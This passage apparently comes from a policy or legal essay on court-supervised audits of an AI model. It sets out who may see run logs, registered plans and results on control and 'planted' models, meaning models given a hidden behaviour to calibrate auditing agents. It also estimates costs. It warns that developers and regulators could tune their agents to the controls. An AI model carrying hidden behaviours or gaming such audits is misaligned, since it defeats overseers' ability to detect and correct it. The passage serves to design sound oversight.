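| Number of runs each relying party made on the target, including pilots and stopped runs, with results | Everyone |
| Registered plan, and every departure from it | Everyone |
| Results for each control and planted model, including failed calibrations | Everyone |
| Complete logs of the twenty final runs | Both parties |
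| Logs of a party's private runs, if it relies on any agent's finding | The opponent's expert, under a secrecy order |
| The model's weights and the developer's confidential instructions | The neutral laboratory |

In this case the regulator files the 12 exploratory runs that led to its suspicion, two of which were hits. The developer made 30 private runs and has to file all of them if it wants to tell the court that its own agent found nothing. If it only challenges the laboratory's methods, it can keep those runs private, and the court still has 20 runs and 1,000 answers that neither party could select.

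Calibration and the final test take 1,800 runs, which would cost about $3,000 at the $1.68 per run in Miao and colleagues' data-analysis experiment. Runs with interpretability tools may cost several times as much, and training 89 control and planted models would probably cost more than the runs. A regulator could reuse those models in cases that involve the same base model if it kept some unused for each new agent. Otherwise developers and regulators would start tuning their agents to the controls.
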